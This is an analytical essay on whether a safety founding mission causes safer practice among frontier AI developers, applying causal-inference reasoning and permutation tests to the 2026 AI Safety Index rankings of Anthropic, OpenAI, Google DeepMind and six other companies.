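# Does a safety founding mission make AI developers safer, or do other factors explain the difference?

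## What it would mean for a mission to cause safer practice

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some grew inside older technology firms, and others started with an ordinary commercial plan. A few started with a safety founding mission, meaning that the founders stated in a charter, an announcement or a legal filing that their purpose put the safety of advanced AI first. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the clearest example, though people disagree about which other companies belong with it. Whether such a mission changes what a company later does matters to governments deciding how far to trust developers' promises, and to engineers deciding where to work.

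The question comes up because the *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine developers in July 2026, as the previous edition had, though with a grade of only C+. The index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is the best-known comparison of its kind. It grades safety practice, meaning what a developer does about risk: testing, safeguards, disclosure, governance and keeping its commitments.

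Perhaps the mission caused that result, because founders who worried about AI hired people who shared their worry, and together they wrote stricter rules than they otherwise would have. The cause could also be something that accompanies the mission. Anthropic is also American, is among the leading developers, and sells access to closed models, which customers can use but not download. A company with those traits and no mission might behave much the same way.

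Some critics go further and treat the mission as marketing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (November 2026) says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories and came out one day before the company's public offering, which raised more than $81 billion. The signatories include the chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible because the index compares companies with each other, while the signatories hold Anthropic to a standard they think no company meets. The question of what a mission does is also about how companies compare, and a mission could make a company safer than its rivals and still leave it unsafe.

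The nine developers in the index are:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in San Francisco in 2021.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.
- xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 and which makes Grok.
- Mistral, a Paris company that former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2023.
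- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund in 2023.
- Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese retailer Alibaba and the maker of the Qwen models.
- Z.ai, a Beijing company that came out of Tsinghua University in 2019.

### The same company without the mission

To claim that a mission caused safer practice is to claim something about a company that never existed. Call Anthropic's actual practice Y₁, and call Y₀ the practice of the same company if its founders had set it up without the mission. The effect of the mission is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe Y₀, so people compare Anthropic with other companies instead, and what they get is this:

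observed gap = (average of Y₁ − Y₀ among companies with a mission) + (average Y₀ among companies with a mission − average Y₀ among companies without one)

The first bracket is the effect of the mission. The second is a head start, which is how far ahead the companies with missions would have been without them. Suppose companies with missions score 1.5 points higher and would have scored 1.0 higher anyway. The mission then adds 0.5 points. If missions were assigned at random, the head start would average zero, but founders choose their missions for reasons that also affect how they run a company.

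This makes "the same company" hard to define. Suppose Anthropic's founders had been just as worried about safety but had written a charter that never mentioned it. They would probably still have hired safety researchers, and the effect of the words might be small. If we also remove the worry, the mission's effect could be large, but it's unclear whether the company would exist, since concern about safety is part of why the founders left OpenAI. The realistic alternative to Anthropic may be a larger OpenAI that still employs them.

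Which version matters depends on who is asking. A legislator thinking of requiring safety language in company charters needs the first version, because a law can change a charter but not what founders believe. An investor choosing between founding teams needs something closer to the second. Here "mission" means the stated purpose, so the founders' beliefs count as a separate factor, which is hard to account for because nobody has a good measure of them.

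### Drawing the arrows

A causal diagram is a way to keep these factors straight. Each factor is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may directly affect the second. The arrows can't form a loop, so a factor that both influences another and later responds to it has to appear twice, with dates. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, build their guide to these diagrams from three patterns. (Judea Pearl also signed the statement against Anthropic, though the method doesn't depend on that opinion.)

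In the first pattern, a chain, one factor affects a second, which affects a third. The middle factor is called a mediator. Staff are the obvious example, because a safety mission attracts researchers who care about safety, and they run better tests.

The second pattern is a fork, in which one factor, called a confounder, affects two others and so makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Home country is a plausible confounder because it can affect both a developer's mission and its safety practice. A founder in San Francisco in 2021 was far more likely than a founder in Hangzhou to know people who worried about advanced AI, and the two founders also went on to face different laws. The Future of Life Institute, for example, attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation and not to any initiative of the companies.

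The third pattern is a collider, where two factors both affect a third. It creates a misleading link between the two factors only when the analyst holds their common effect fixed or looks only at cases that share it.

"Holding fixed", or adjusting, means comparing companies that are alike on some factor, for example comparing American developers only with other American developers. Holding a confounder fixed removes a false link. Holding a mediator fixed removes part of the real effect. The job, then, is to close the misleading paths between mission and practice and leave the causal ones open. For AI developers the diagram looks roughly like this:

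| Factor | When it takes shape | Arrows | What happens when an analyst holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | Before founding | To mission, law and practice | A false link goes away |
| Firm age | At founding | To mission and practice | A false link goes away, in principle |
| Founders' beliefs | Before founding | To mission, investors, staff and practice | The effect of the stated mission remains, but nobody can measure beliefs well |
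| Closed weights | Usually after founding | From mission and commercial motives; to practice | Part of the effect may go away |
| Investors | Mostly after founding | From mission and beliefs; to practice | Part of the effect may go away |
| Staff | After founding | From mission and beliefs; to practice | Part of the effect goes away |
| Race position | After founding, and it keeps moving | From staff, money and mission; to practice | Part of the effect may go away, and a new false link may appear |
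| Law | Before and after founding | From home country and from lobbying; to practice | Mostly a false link goes away |

Several of these arrows are guesses, drawn so that anyone who disagrees can say which one is wrong. The law row, for example, depends on whether developers influence the laws countries make. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". If the company's mission helped to shape a law, self-serving or not, then some of the law's effects are effects of the mission, and the law binds Anthropic's rivals too.

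### Why the order in time matters

The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke have a rule of thumb, quoted by Cinelli and colleagues, for choosing which factors to hold fixed: good controls were already settled when the cause of interest arose, and bad controls could be results of it. The classic example is the effect of a college degree on earnings. Comparing graduates and non-graduates within the same occupation leaves out part of the degree's effect, because a degree helps people get into better-paid occupations. The comparison can also be misleading because someone who reached a white-collar job without a degree is probably unusual in some other way.

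By this rule, it is fairly safe to adjust for home country, since founders rarely pick a country in order to carry out a mission. It is not safe to adjust for closed weights, because they may be one of the ways the mission affects practice. A company may keep its models closed because its founders fear how others would use them. But it may also do so because selling access is profitable, which would make closed weights a rival explanation. Both reasons probably apply to Anthropic.

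To see how much this can matter, suppose a mission itself raises a company's score by 1.0 point, 0.6 by keeping weights closed and 0.4 through everything else. Suppose also that companies with missions more often have commercial reasons to stay closed, which adds 0.5 to the raw gap. Comparing all companies then gives a gap of 1.5 points, while comparing only closed developers gives 0.4. The true effect is sure to fall between the two figures, as it does here, only if the commercial motive affects practice solely through closed weights and all the influences push the same way. Even so, reporting both figures is more honest than reporting either alone.

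The same problem arises with investors. If some investors back a company because it promises caution, their backing is a result of the promise, so comparing Anthropic only with companies that have equally patient backers would hide one of the main things a mission might do. We can also ask what effect the mission has other than through investors, which Cinelli and colleagues call a direct effect, as opposed to the total effect, but holding investors fixed is not enough to measure it. Suppose a founder's reputation attracts patient investors and, separately, good safety engineers. Among companies with patient investors, the ones without a mission probably got them through reputation, and so they have better engineers than usual. The comparison then makes the mission look less effective than it is.

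Cinelli and colleagues argue that the timing rule is neither necessary nor sufficient. One of their examples is a factor that comes before the supposed cause but still biases the estimate if adjusted for. Here, that factor might be whether a founder used to work at a leading AI laboratory. Suppose people get such jobs either because they worry about AI risk or because they are exceptionally good engineers. Worry later leads to a safety mission, and engineering skill leads to better safeguards. The two traits may be unrelated among founders as a whole, but they are related among former laboratory employees, because anyone who didn't get the job through worry got it through skill. Adjusting for the old job would therefore create a link between mission and safeguards that wasn't there before, even though the job came before the mission.

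### Who gets into the comparison

"Selection" has two meanings, and both apply here. Many economists use "selection bias" for the head start described above, which arises because founders select their own missions. Cinelli and colleagues use it for the way cases get into the data.

The standard illustration is the birth-weight paradox. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses, even though smoking doesn't protect them. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's baby with low birth weight must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be deadlier than smoking.

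Rankings of AI developers have a filter of the same sort. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard from April 2026, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. If caution slows a company down, a safety-branded developer needs an offsetting advantage to reach the frontier, such as unusual talent or a lot of money, which also pays for testing teams. Mission and money would then go together within the ranking even if they don't in general, and readers would credit the mission with testing that the money paid for. If missions instead speed companies up by attracting talent, the ranking would understate the mission's effect. In either case, the ranking leaves out any developer that took its mission seriously enough to fall far behind.

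### When developers copy each other

All of this assumes no spillover, which occurs when one developer's practice changes another's. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat from an earlier promise to pause on its own had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Safety frameworks are the policies in which companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. This is an opinion about influence, not a measurement, and the dates don't fully support it, since OpenAI had already allowed itself in April 2025 to loosen its requirements if a competitor released something risky. Still, according to reviewers, all the leading frameworks apply strict rules only as long as competitors follow similar ones.

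Spillover can completely hide a mission's effect. If Anthropic adopts a good practice because of its mission and every other company copies it, the gap between them closes and the mission appears to have had no effect, even though it improved practice across the industry. If Anthropic drops a promise and the others drop theirs too, the gap stays the same while the whole industry gets less safe. Detecting a change that all companies share requires looking at what happened over time, not just comparing companies with each other.

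### Factors that come as a package

The last difficulty is collinearity, where two factors almost always occur together. The three companies at the top of the index all have American owners, sell mainly closed models and are among the leading developers. *Controls*, a chapter in an online guide to data analysis, explains that adjusting for many overlapping factors at once leaves too little variation to estimate the effect. A sample of nine companies has hardly any variation to begin with. Individual exceptions help more than any adjustment does. xAI is American and received a failing grade, so being American can't be enough by itself to earn a high one.

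Firm age could bias the comparison in either direction. Young companies lack the compliance departments that older ones inherit. Google, Meta and Alibaba had lawyers, privacy officers and security teams long before they had chatbots, while Anthropic had to build all of that from nothing. If youth is a handicap, Anthropic's lead is more impressive than it looks. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all date from 2023, which fits the idea that young firms do worse. But timing would explain their grades just as well. They started after ChatGPT had shown how much money there was in AI, whereas Anthropic started in 2021, when a founder may have had more reason to think about safety and less reason to hurry.

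No calculation can separate the effect of a company's age from that of its founding year, because in any given year its age is that year minus its founding year. *A Fundamentally Sensible Question*, a post on the website of Angrist and Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, describes the same problem with schoolchildren. While pupils are still in school, their current age equals their starting age plus their years of schooling, so the data can't yield three separate effects. Later editions of the index won't help, since every company gets a year older each year while the whole industry changes. The textbook's solution is to add children who have left school. The nearest equivalent among developers is a new AI laboratory inside an old company with an established compliance department, as at Meta. That provides some evidence on whether inherited departments matter, but none on whether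 2021 was a better year than 2023 to found a careful company.

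## Which developers were founded for safety

To compare companies that have a safety mission with companies that don't, one first has to decide which are which. Almost everyone counts Anthropic as a safety company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also have some claim to be included, because at least one founder of each had warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The classification depends on whether one judges by the founders' stated purpose, the legal form they chose, what they had done before, or how the company presents itself today.

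### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic is mostly easy to classify as founded for safety. When it announced its first big investment in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it would build large models that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and she and her brother Dario brought at least nine other OpenAI employees with them. The team's earlier work included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped define the field. It also included GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and research showing that models improve predictably as they get bigger. Critics hold GPT-3 and the research on model size against the founders because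 that work helped start the race that Anthropic warns about.

Anthropic's legal purpose is vaguer than its announcement. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the purpose clauses from certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions replace the phrase about improvement with humanity's long-term benefit, and neither wording includes the word "safety".

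Safe Superintelligence is a purer case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that it would release nothing else first. In July 2023, Sutskever and his OpenAI colleague Jan Leike had already written that "we don't have a solution" for controlling such a system, a passage quoted in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023). However, the founders of Safe Superintelligence also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

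### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The only reference to safety in this purpose was the word "safely", in the founders' statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted this text on the Future of Life Institute's website on the day of the announcement. The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's own site. The copy on OpenAI's site today (OpenAI, 2015) ends the sentence at "as possible", without "safely", so a copy from 2015 is the better source for classifying the company by its founding announcement.

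Either way, safety was a condition on OpenAI's purpose, not the purpose itself. Other early documents give it more weight. In its tax filing for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase through later filings until all mention of safety disappeared in 2024. OpenAI went much further in its 2018 charter, where it committed to doing the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) safe. It also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system first, and to help it instead.

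OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, more than two years after its founding, so the charter can't settle whether OpenAI was founded for safety, though it clearly would if it were a founding document. It's hard to say whether the charter spelled out what the founders had always meant or added something new. That same month, Clark (2018) told Congress on OpenAI's behalf that much of its research was about pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and listed safety as one contribution among several. (Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic.) The state of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, takes a middle position. Delaware News (2025) describes the nonprofit's mission as ensuring that general AI benefits everyone, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

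Some of the founders had already worried about AI. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk had been saying similar things since 2014.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated mission was about capability: to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Yet Legg was one of the first people in the industry to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

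When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the press reported that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. If so, they got a safety mechanism that few founders have asked a buyer for. But Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders can't tell whether it did anything. DeepMind later negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

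Google DeepMind's classification also depends on which founding counts. The company in the rankings dates from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory. Google began in 1998 as a search engine. Google DeepMind can accurately be described as a company whose founders worried about safety or as a division of an advertising business.

### xAI

Musk started xAI after years of warning about AI, which he said had the potential for "civilisational destruction", according to TechCentral. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In July he said the company's purpose was "just trying to understand the universe", as Shin reported. He argued that this purpose would make AI safer, because a "maximally curious" AI would find humanity more interesting than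 a world without it and would therefore leave people alone. He also said xAI was there to compete with OpenAI, according to the company's summary of the launch talk, reproduced in a forum post called *Elon Musk Announces xAI*.

Musk's safety plan is thin, but a test of stated purpose doesn't measure the quality of the plan. It is hard to count safety as his stated purpose because he presented it as a welcome result of curiosity. DeepSeek also says that it pursues general AI out of curiosity, and nobody calls it a safety company for that reason.

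xAI began as an ordinary for-profit company in Nevada and became a benefit corporation in April 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", with no mention of AI. The status required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and a year later was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation. By the end of March 2026, all eleven researchers who had founded the company with Musk had left. SpaceX, which bought xAI that February, renamed it SpaceXSI in October.

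### How the list grows

The other five developers in the index (Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek) are useful contrasts because nobody seriously claims they were founded for safety. Meta began as a social network, and Alibaba's stated mission is to make it easy to do business anywhere. Mistral's founders offered efficient, open models from a European company. Z.ai's slogan is about teaching machines to think like humans. All five are ordinary for-profit companies. Some do safety work, but their founders didn't give safety as a reason for starting them.

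For present-day marketing, the table uses a sign that is easy to check, which is whether the company publishes a safety framework.

| Developer | Safety was the main stated purpose | Public-benefit legal form in the first year | A founder had warned of catastrophe | Presents itself as managing extreme risks today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Partly, as a condition | Yes, as a nonprofit | Yes | Yes |
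| xAI | Partly, as a hoped-for result | Yes, until May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No | No | No | No |
| *Clear passes among the nine* | *1* | *3* | *4* | *5* |
| Safe Superintelligence (not in the index) | Yes | None announced | Yes | Yes, in its name |

The number of safety-branded developers in the index ranges from one to five, depending on the test. Small changes to a test also matter. Counting only companies that have a public-benefit form today removes xAI and leaves Anthropic and OpenAI. If the official purpose must mention safety, OpenAI passes on its 2016 tax filing and Anthropic fails. Because it excludes Anthropic, that test doesn't measure what people mean by a safety company.

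Stated purpose is the best of the four tests, because the question is about stated missions. Legal form depends partly on lawyers and tax, and a founder's old warnings may have little to do with the company they later build, as may be the case with Musk. Marketing is the weakest test because talking about safety takes little effort, and the institute found that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what the companies did.

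A strict reading of stated purpose leaves only Anthropic on the list of developers founded for safety, so anything else unusual about Anthropic looks like an effect of its mission. Adding OpenAI makes two, but they are hardly independent cases because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. It is sensible to use the strict list and also report the result with OpenAI added, accepting that the two results may differ.

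### Why the label has to come before the grades

In hard cases, we shouldn't use a company's later behaviour to decide whether it was founded for safety. If we exclude companies for behaving badly, the ones left on the list will look safe whether or not their founding mission had any effect. Many people would exclude OpenAI because they think it stopped behaving like a safety company.

Suppose two companies with safety missions score 3 and 1, and two companies without them both score 2. Both groups average 2, so the mission makes no visible difference. If someone then decides that the company scoring 1 has betrayed its mission and moves it to the other group, the safety group averages 3 and the other group about 1.7. The mission now appears to have a large effect, although no company has changed.

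The same thing can happen less openly when the label and the score depend partly on the same fact. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on legal structure and counts public-benefit status in their favour, so anyone who labels companies by legal form and then compares their grades is partly comparing legal form with itself. The effect is small here because structure is one of four governance indicators, and governance is one of six equally weighted domains. If reviewers also weighted the four indicators equally, which the institute left up to them, structure would make up a twenty-fourth of the overall score. Even the difference between an A+ and an F on structure would then change the total by only 0.18 points, while Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 0.65. The overlap would be much larger if companies were labelled by their safety frameworks, which make up a whole domain.

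A company can also lose its label, as xAI did when it stopped being a benefit corporation, two years before the institute finished gathering evidence for its latest grades in June 2026. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients in a trial stop taking the drug. They usually analyse all patients in the group they started in, because those who quit may differ from those who continue, for instance by being sicker. By the same reasoning, a company founded for safety stays on the list even after it drops the safety wording. If commercial pressure often erodes missions, removing the companies where this happened would hide it.

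One limitation of classifying developers by founding mission is that a company that abandoned its mission after a year provides little evidence about what it's like to work under one for ten. A researcher who wants to know that should record the dates when each mission was in force and compare conduct before and after, which is a different study from comparing founding types.

Researchers comparing founding types should write down their rule for classifying developers before they look at the scores. The rule should specify the test, which documents count, the cutoff date for those documents, and how to treat borderline cases like OpenAI. Anyone writing the rule in December 2026 will already know which developer ranked first. Critics can still apply a written rule to the same documents, and researchers who report results for every reasonable list of safety-founded developers can't choose only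 the most flattering list.

### The companies nobody grades

Even a perfect labeling of developers as safety-founded or not would cover only companies that appear in a ranking. The institute's rule that a developer should have deployed leading models excludes Safe Superintelligence. That company has the clearest safety mission of any here, but it planned to deploy nothing until it had finished.

An index with the same requirement would have left out Anthropic for its first two years. In 2021 Dario Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Anthropic was still describing its work as research when it raised another $580 million in 2022, and it didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023.

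Anthropic is in the rankings partly because of its own idea of how to be safe. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. OpenAI's charter contains a similar argument, that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. Most of the safety missions that get graded therefore include a reason to race. If OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing and assist a rival, it would eventually drop out of the rankings.

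The rankings probably understate how much a mission can reduce harm to the public, because they leave out companies that have released nothing and so have hurt no users. But leaving these companies out may also overstate how much a mission improves a company's grade. The index gives credit for published tests, disclosed instructions to models and outside reviews of released systems, and a company with no product has little of this to show, so Safe Superintelligence could get a poor grade even if it put the public at less risk than any company on the list.

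Exceptions to the selection rule may also bias the comparison against companies without a safety mission. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. Mistral fills the place reserved for Europe. Neither was founded for safety, and both failed. No exception brought in a struggling company that was founded for safety. If falling behind makes good practice harder, for example because there is less money for testing, companies without a safety mission look worse than they would if the institute treated struggling companies in both groups alike.

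## The 2026 AI Safety Index and what nine companies can prove

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It rests on 37 indicators, which are particular things a company does or fails to do, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or paying outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment: how well the company and outside experts test its models for dangerous abilities.
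- Current harms: safety benchmark results, privacy, the record of incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks: the quality of the published policy, if there is one.
- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability: legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: what the company publishes, which voluntary agreements it signs and how it lobbies.

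The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Most of the evidence came from benchmark results, the press, and public documents such as the safety reports that companies release with their models. On April 20 the institute also sent each company 35 survey questions about things outsiders can't easily see, such as how employees can report concerns and how the company uses its models internally.

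Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew about from A+ (4.3) to F (0), using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

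| Place | Developer | Score | Answered the survey | Lead over the next developer | Fall in one domain that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | 0.38 | 2.28 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| 4 | Meta | 1.32 | Yes | 0.44 | 2.64 |
| 5 | Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | 0.22 | 1.32 |
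| 7 | xAI | 0.65 | No | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 | No | | |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. The institute grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

A company's score depends heavily on what it publishes. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or good ones it hasn't made public, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It also leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

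The reviewers also knew which company they were grading. A reviewer who already thinks Anthropic is more careful than other companies may read its ambiguous documents more generously. The mission would then raise Anthropic's score by improving its reputation, even if it changed none of the company's practices. Blind grading would be hard because reviewers could easily recognise the documents.

The panel's outlook could also affect its judgements. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, describes the panel as prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. They may favour a company whose founders share those concerns, or judge it more harshly for continuing to build AI while warning of catastrophe. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work and its retreat from a promise to pause, so it wasn't simply lenient.

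### Dealing out the labels at random

Anthropic came first of nine developers. If someone assigned the label "safety mission" to one of the nine at random, the top developer would get it 1 time in 9, or about 11% of the time. This is the simplest form of a permutation test, which calculates how often randomly assigned labels would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one observed.

Researchers often take notice of a result only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. If Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies counted as having a safety founding mission, its rank can't meet that standard, because even first place would have an 11% chance of happening in a random ranking. First place would meet the standard only in a ranking of more than 20 companies.

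A longer list of developers founded for safety can give stronger evidence. If OpenAI also counts, the list is one of 36 possible pairs, and only one pair fills the top two places, so a pair chosen at random would have a 1 in 36 chance of doing so. The table shows the same calculation for several lists, first among all nine developers and then among the five with American owners.

| Developers counted as founded for safety | Their places | Chance among all nine | Chance among the five US-owned |
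|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 in 9 (11%) | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1, 2 | 1 in 36 (3%) | 1 in 10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1, 2, 3 | 1 in 84 (1%) | 1 in 10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 1, 2, 7 | 11 in 84 (13%) | 4 in 10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 in 126 (6%) | 2 in 5 |

When a list doesn't fill the top places exactly, the test here counts another set of places as "at least as strong" if its total is the same or lower. The places of the four developers in the bottom row add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 13. Of the 126 ways to choose four places out of nine, seven add up to 13 or less: 1-2-3-4, 1-2-3-5, 1-2-3-6, 1-2-3-7, 1-2-4-5, 1-2-4-6 and 1-3-4-5.

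If we add up scores instead of places, only four of the 126 possible groups of four (3%) have a total as high as these four developers. The same list therefore passes the 5% bar by scores but misses it by places. There is no strong reason to prefer either method, so it would be a mistake to give much weight to which side of 5% a result falls on.

The choice of which companies count as safety-founded matters even more than the method. The lowest figure, 1 in 84, comes from listing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that list is hard to justify without looking at the results. If Google DeepMind qualifies because its founders warned about AI, then xAI qualifies too, because Musk did the same. The obvious reason to leave xAI out is how it has behaved since, but later behaviour shouldn't decide whether a company counts as safety-founded.

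The last column roughly holds home country fixed by comparing only the five American-owned developers. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, and ten ways to pick three, so even if the companies with safety missions took all the top places, the probability of that happening by chance would be at least 1 in 10. Five companies are too few to prove that missions have an effect, however large it is.

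These figures are benchmarks, not evidence of cause, because founders chose their missions rather than being assigned them at random. A low figure makes it hard to believe that the label and the score are unrelated, but it doesn't explain why they are related. American ownership, for example, fits the ranking about as well as the list of Anthropic and OpenAI does. The five American-owned developers took places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and random assignment would do at least that well 4 times in 126, or about 3%.

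Older editions of the index don't make up for the small sample, because the same company has the safety-founding label each time. Anthropic also came first of seven in July 2025, with 2.64 points, and first of eight in December 2025, with 2.67, according to the Future of Life Institute. Multiplying 1/7 by 1/8 by 1/9 to get a chance of 1 in 504 would wrongly treat the three editions as independent tests. If Anthropic does well because it is rich or American, that will help it in every edition. The repeated results do show that its first place isn't a fluke of one panel's judgment.

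### The companies that answered the survey

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and they hold the top five places. If places were assigned at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%, the lowest possible for any division of nine companies into two groups. Answering the survey therefore fits the ranking better than any of the lists of safety-founded developers does.

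The link between answering the survey and ranking higher is partly built into the scoring, because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so it isn't evidence that answering makes AI safer. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A+ on that indicator alone would raise a company's overall score by 0.07, and Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. If the two swapped places, the five companies that answered would rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the probability of them ranking at least that high by chance would double to 2 in 126. Answering also helps indirectly, because reviewers can give credit for internal policies they would otherwise not know about.

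Answering the survey could also reflect how seriously a company takes safety. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing number of responses "shows that they care". A company that expects a good grade has more reason to respond, so good practice may lead to answers rather than the reverse. A safety mission might also make a company more willing to answer, in which case answering would mediate the mission's effect on the grade. But a mission can't be the only reason companies answer, because Meta and Z.ai answered without one.

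In the December 2025 edition, the companies that answered the survey also took the top five places, out of eight, the Future of Life Institute reported. They included xAI but not Meta. In the 2026 edition, xAI didn't answer and fell from fourth to seventh, while Meta answered and rose from sixth to fourth. These changes suggest that answering improves a company's rank, but they aren't strong evidence because other things changed too. Meta, for example, had published a more detailed safety framework.

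The pattern disappears in July 2025. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (as Z.ai was then called) were the only companies to answer the survey, and they came second, fourth and sixth of seven. Three companies picked at random from the seven would do at least that well 20 times in 35. Anthropic came first without answering, and its score rose by just 0.03 in the next edition, when it did answer. Answering the survey may partly explain the order of the companies lower down, but it explains very little of Anthropic's lead.

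### How much one episode can change

The index's overall score is the average of six domain scores, so a company that loses a full point in one domain loses only a sixth of a point overall. One memorable event, such as a broken promise or a refused contract, is therefore unlikely to change the score much, even though people often judge companies by such events.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so it would have to lose 6 × 0.38 = 2.28 points in a single domain to lose first place, assuming OpenAI's score stayed the same. In current harms, reviewers would have to lower Anthropic's grade from a B- to an F. A fall that large is impossible in existential safety, where Anthropic's D+ is worth only 1.3 points. The biggest fall in any domain between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions was about 1.3 points, when Z.ai went from a D+ to an F in risk assessment.

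An episode could do more damage if it affected several domains. A serious accident might count as a current harm, as a sign of poor testing and as a failure of internal monitoring, which falls under existential safety. Anthropic would then need to lose an average of 0.76 points across the three domains. That is a large drop, but it's easier to imagine than a fall from a B- to an F.

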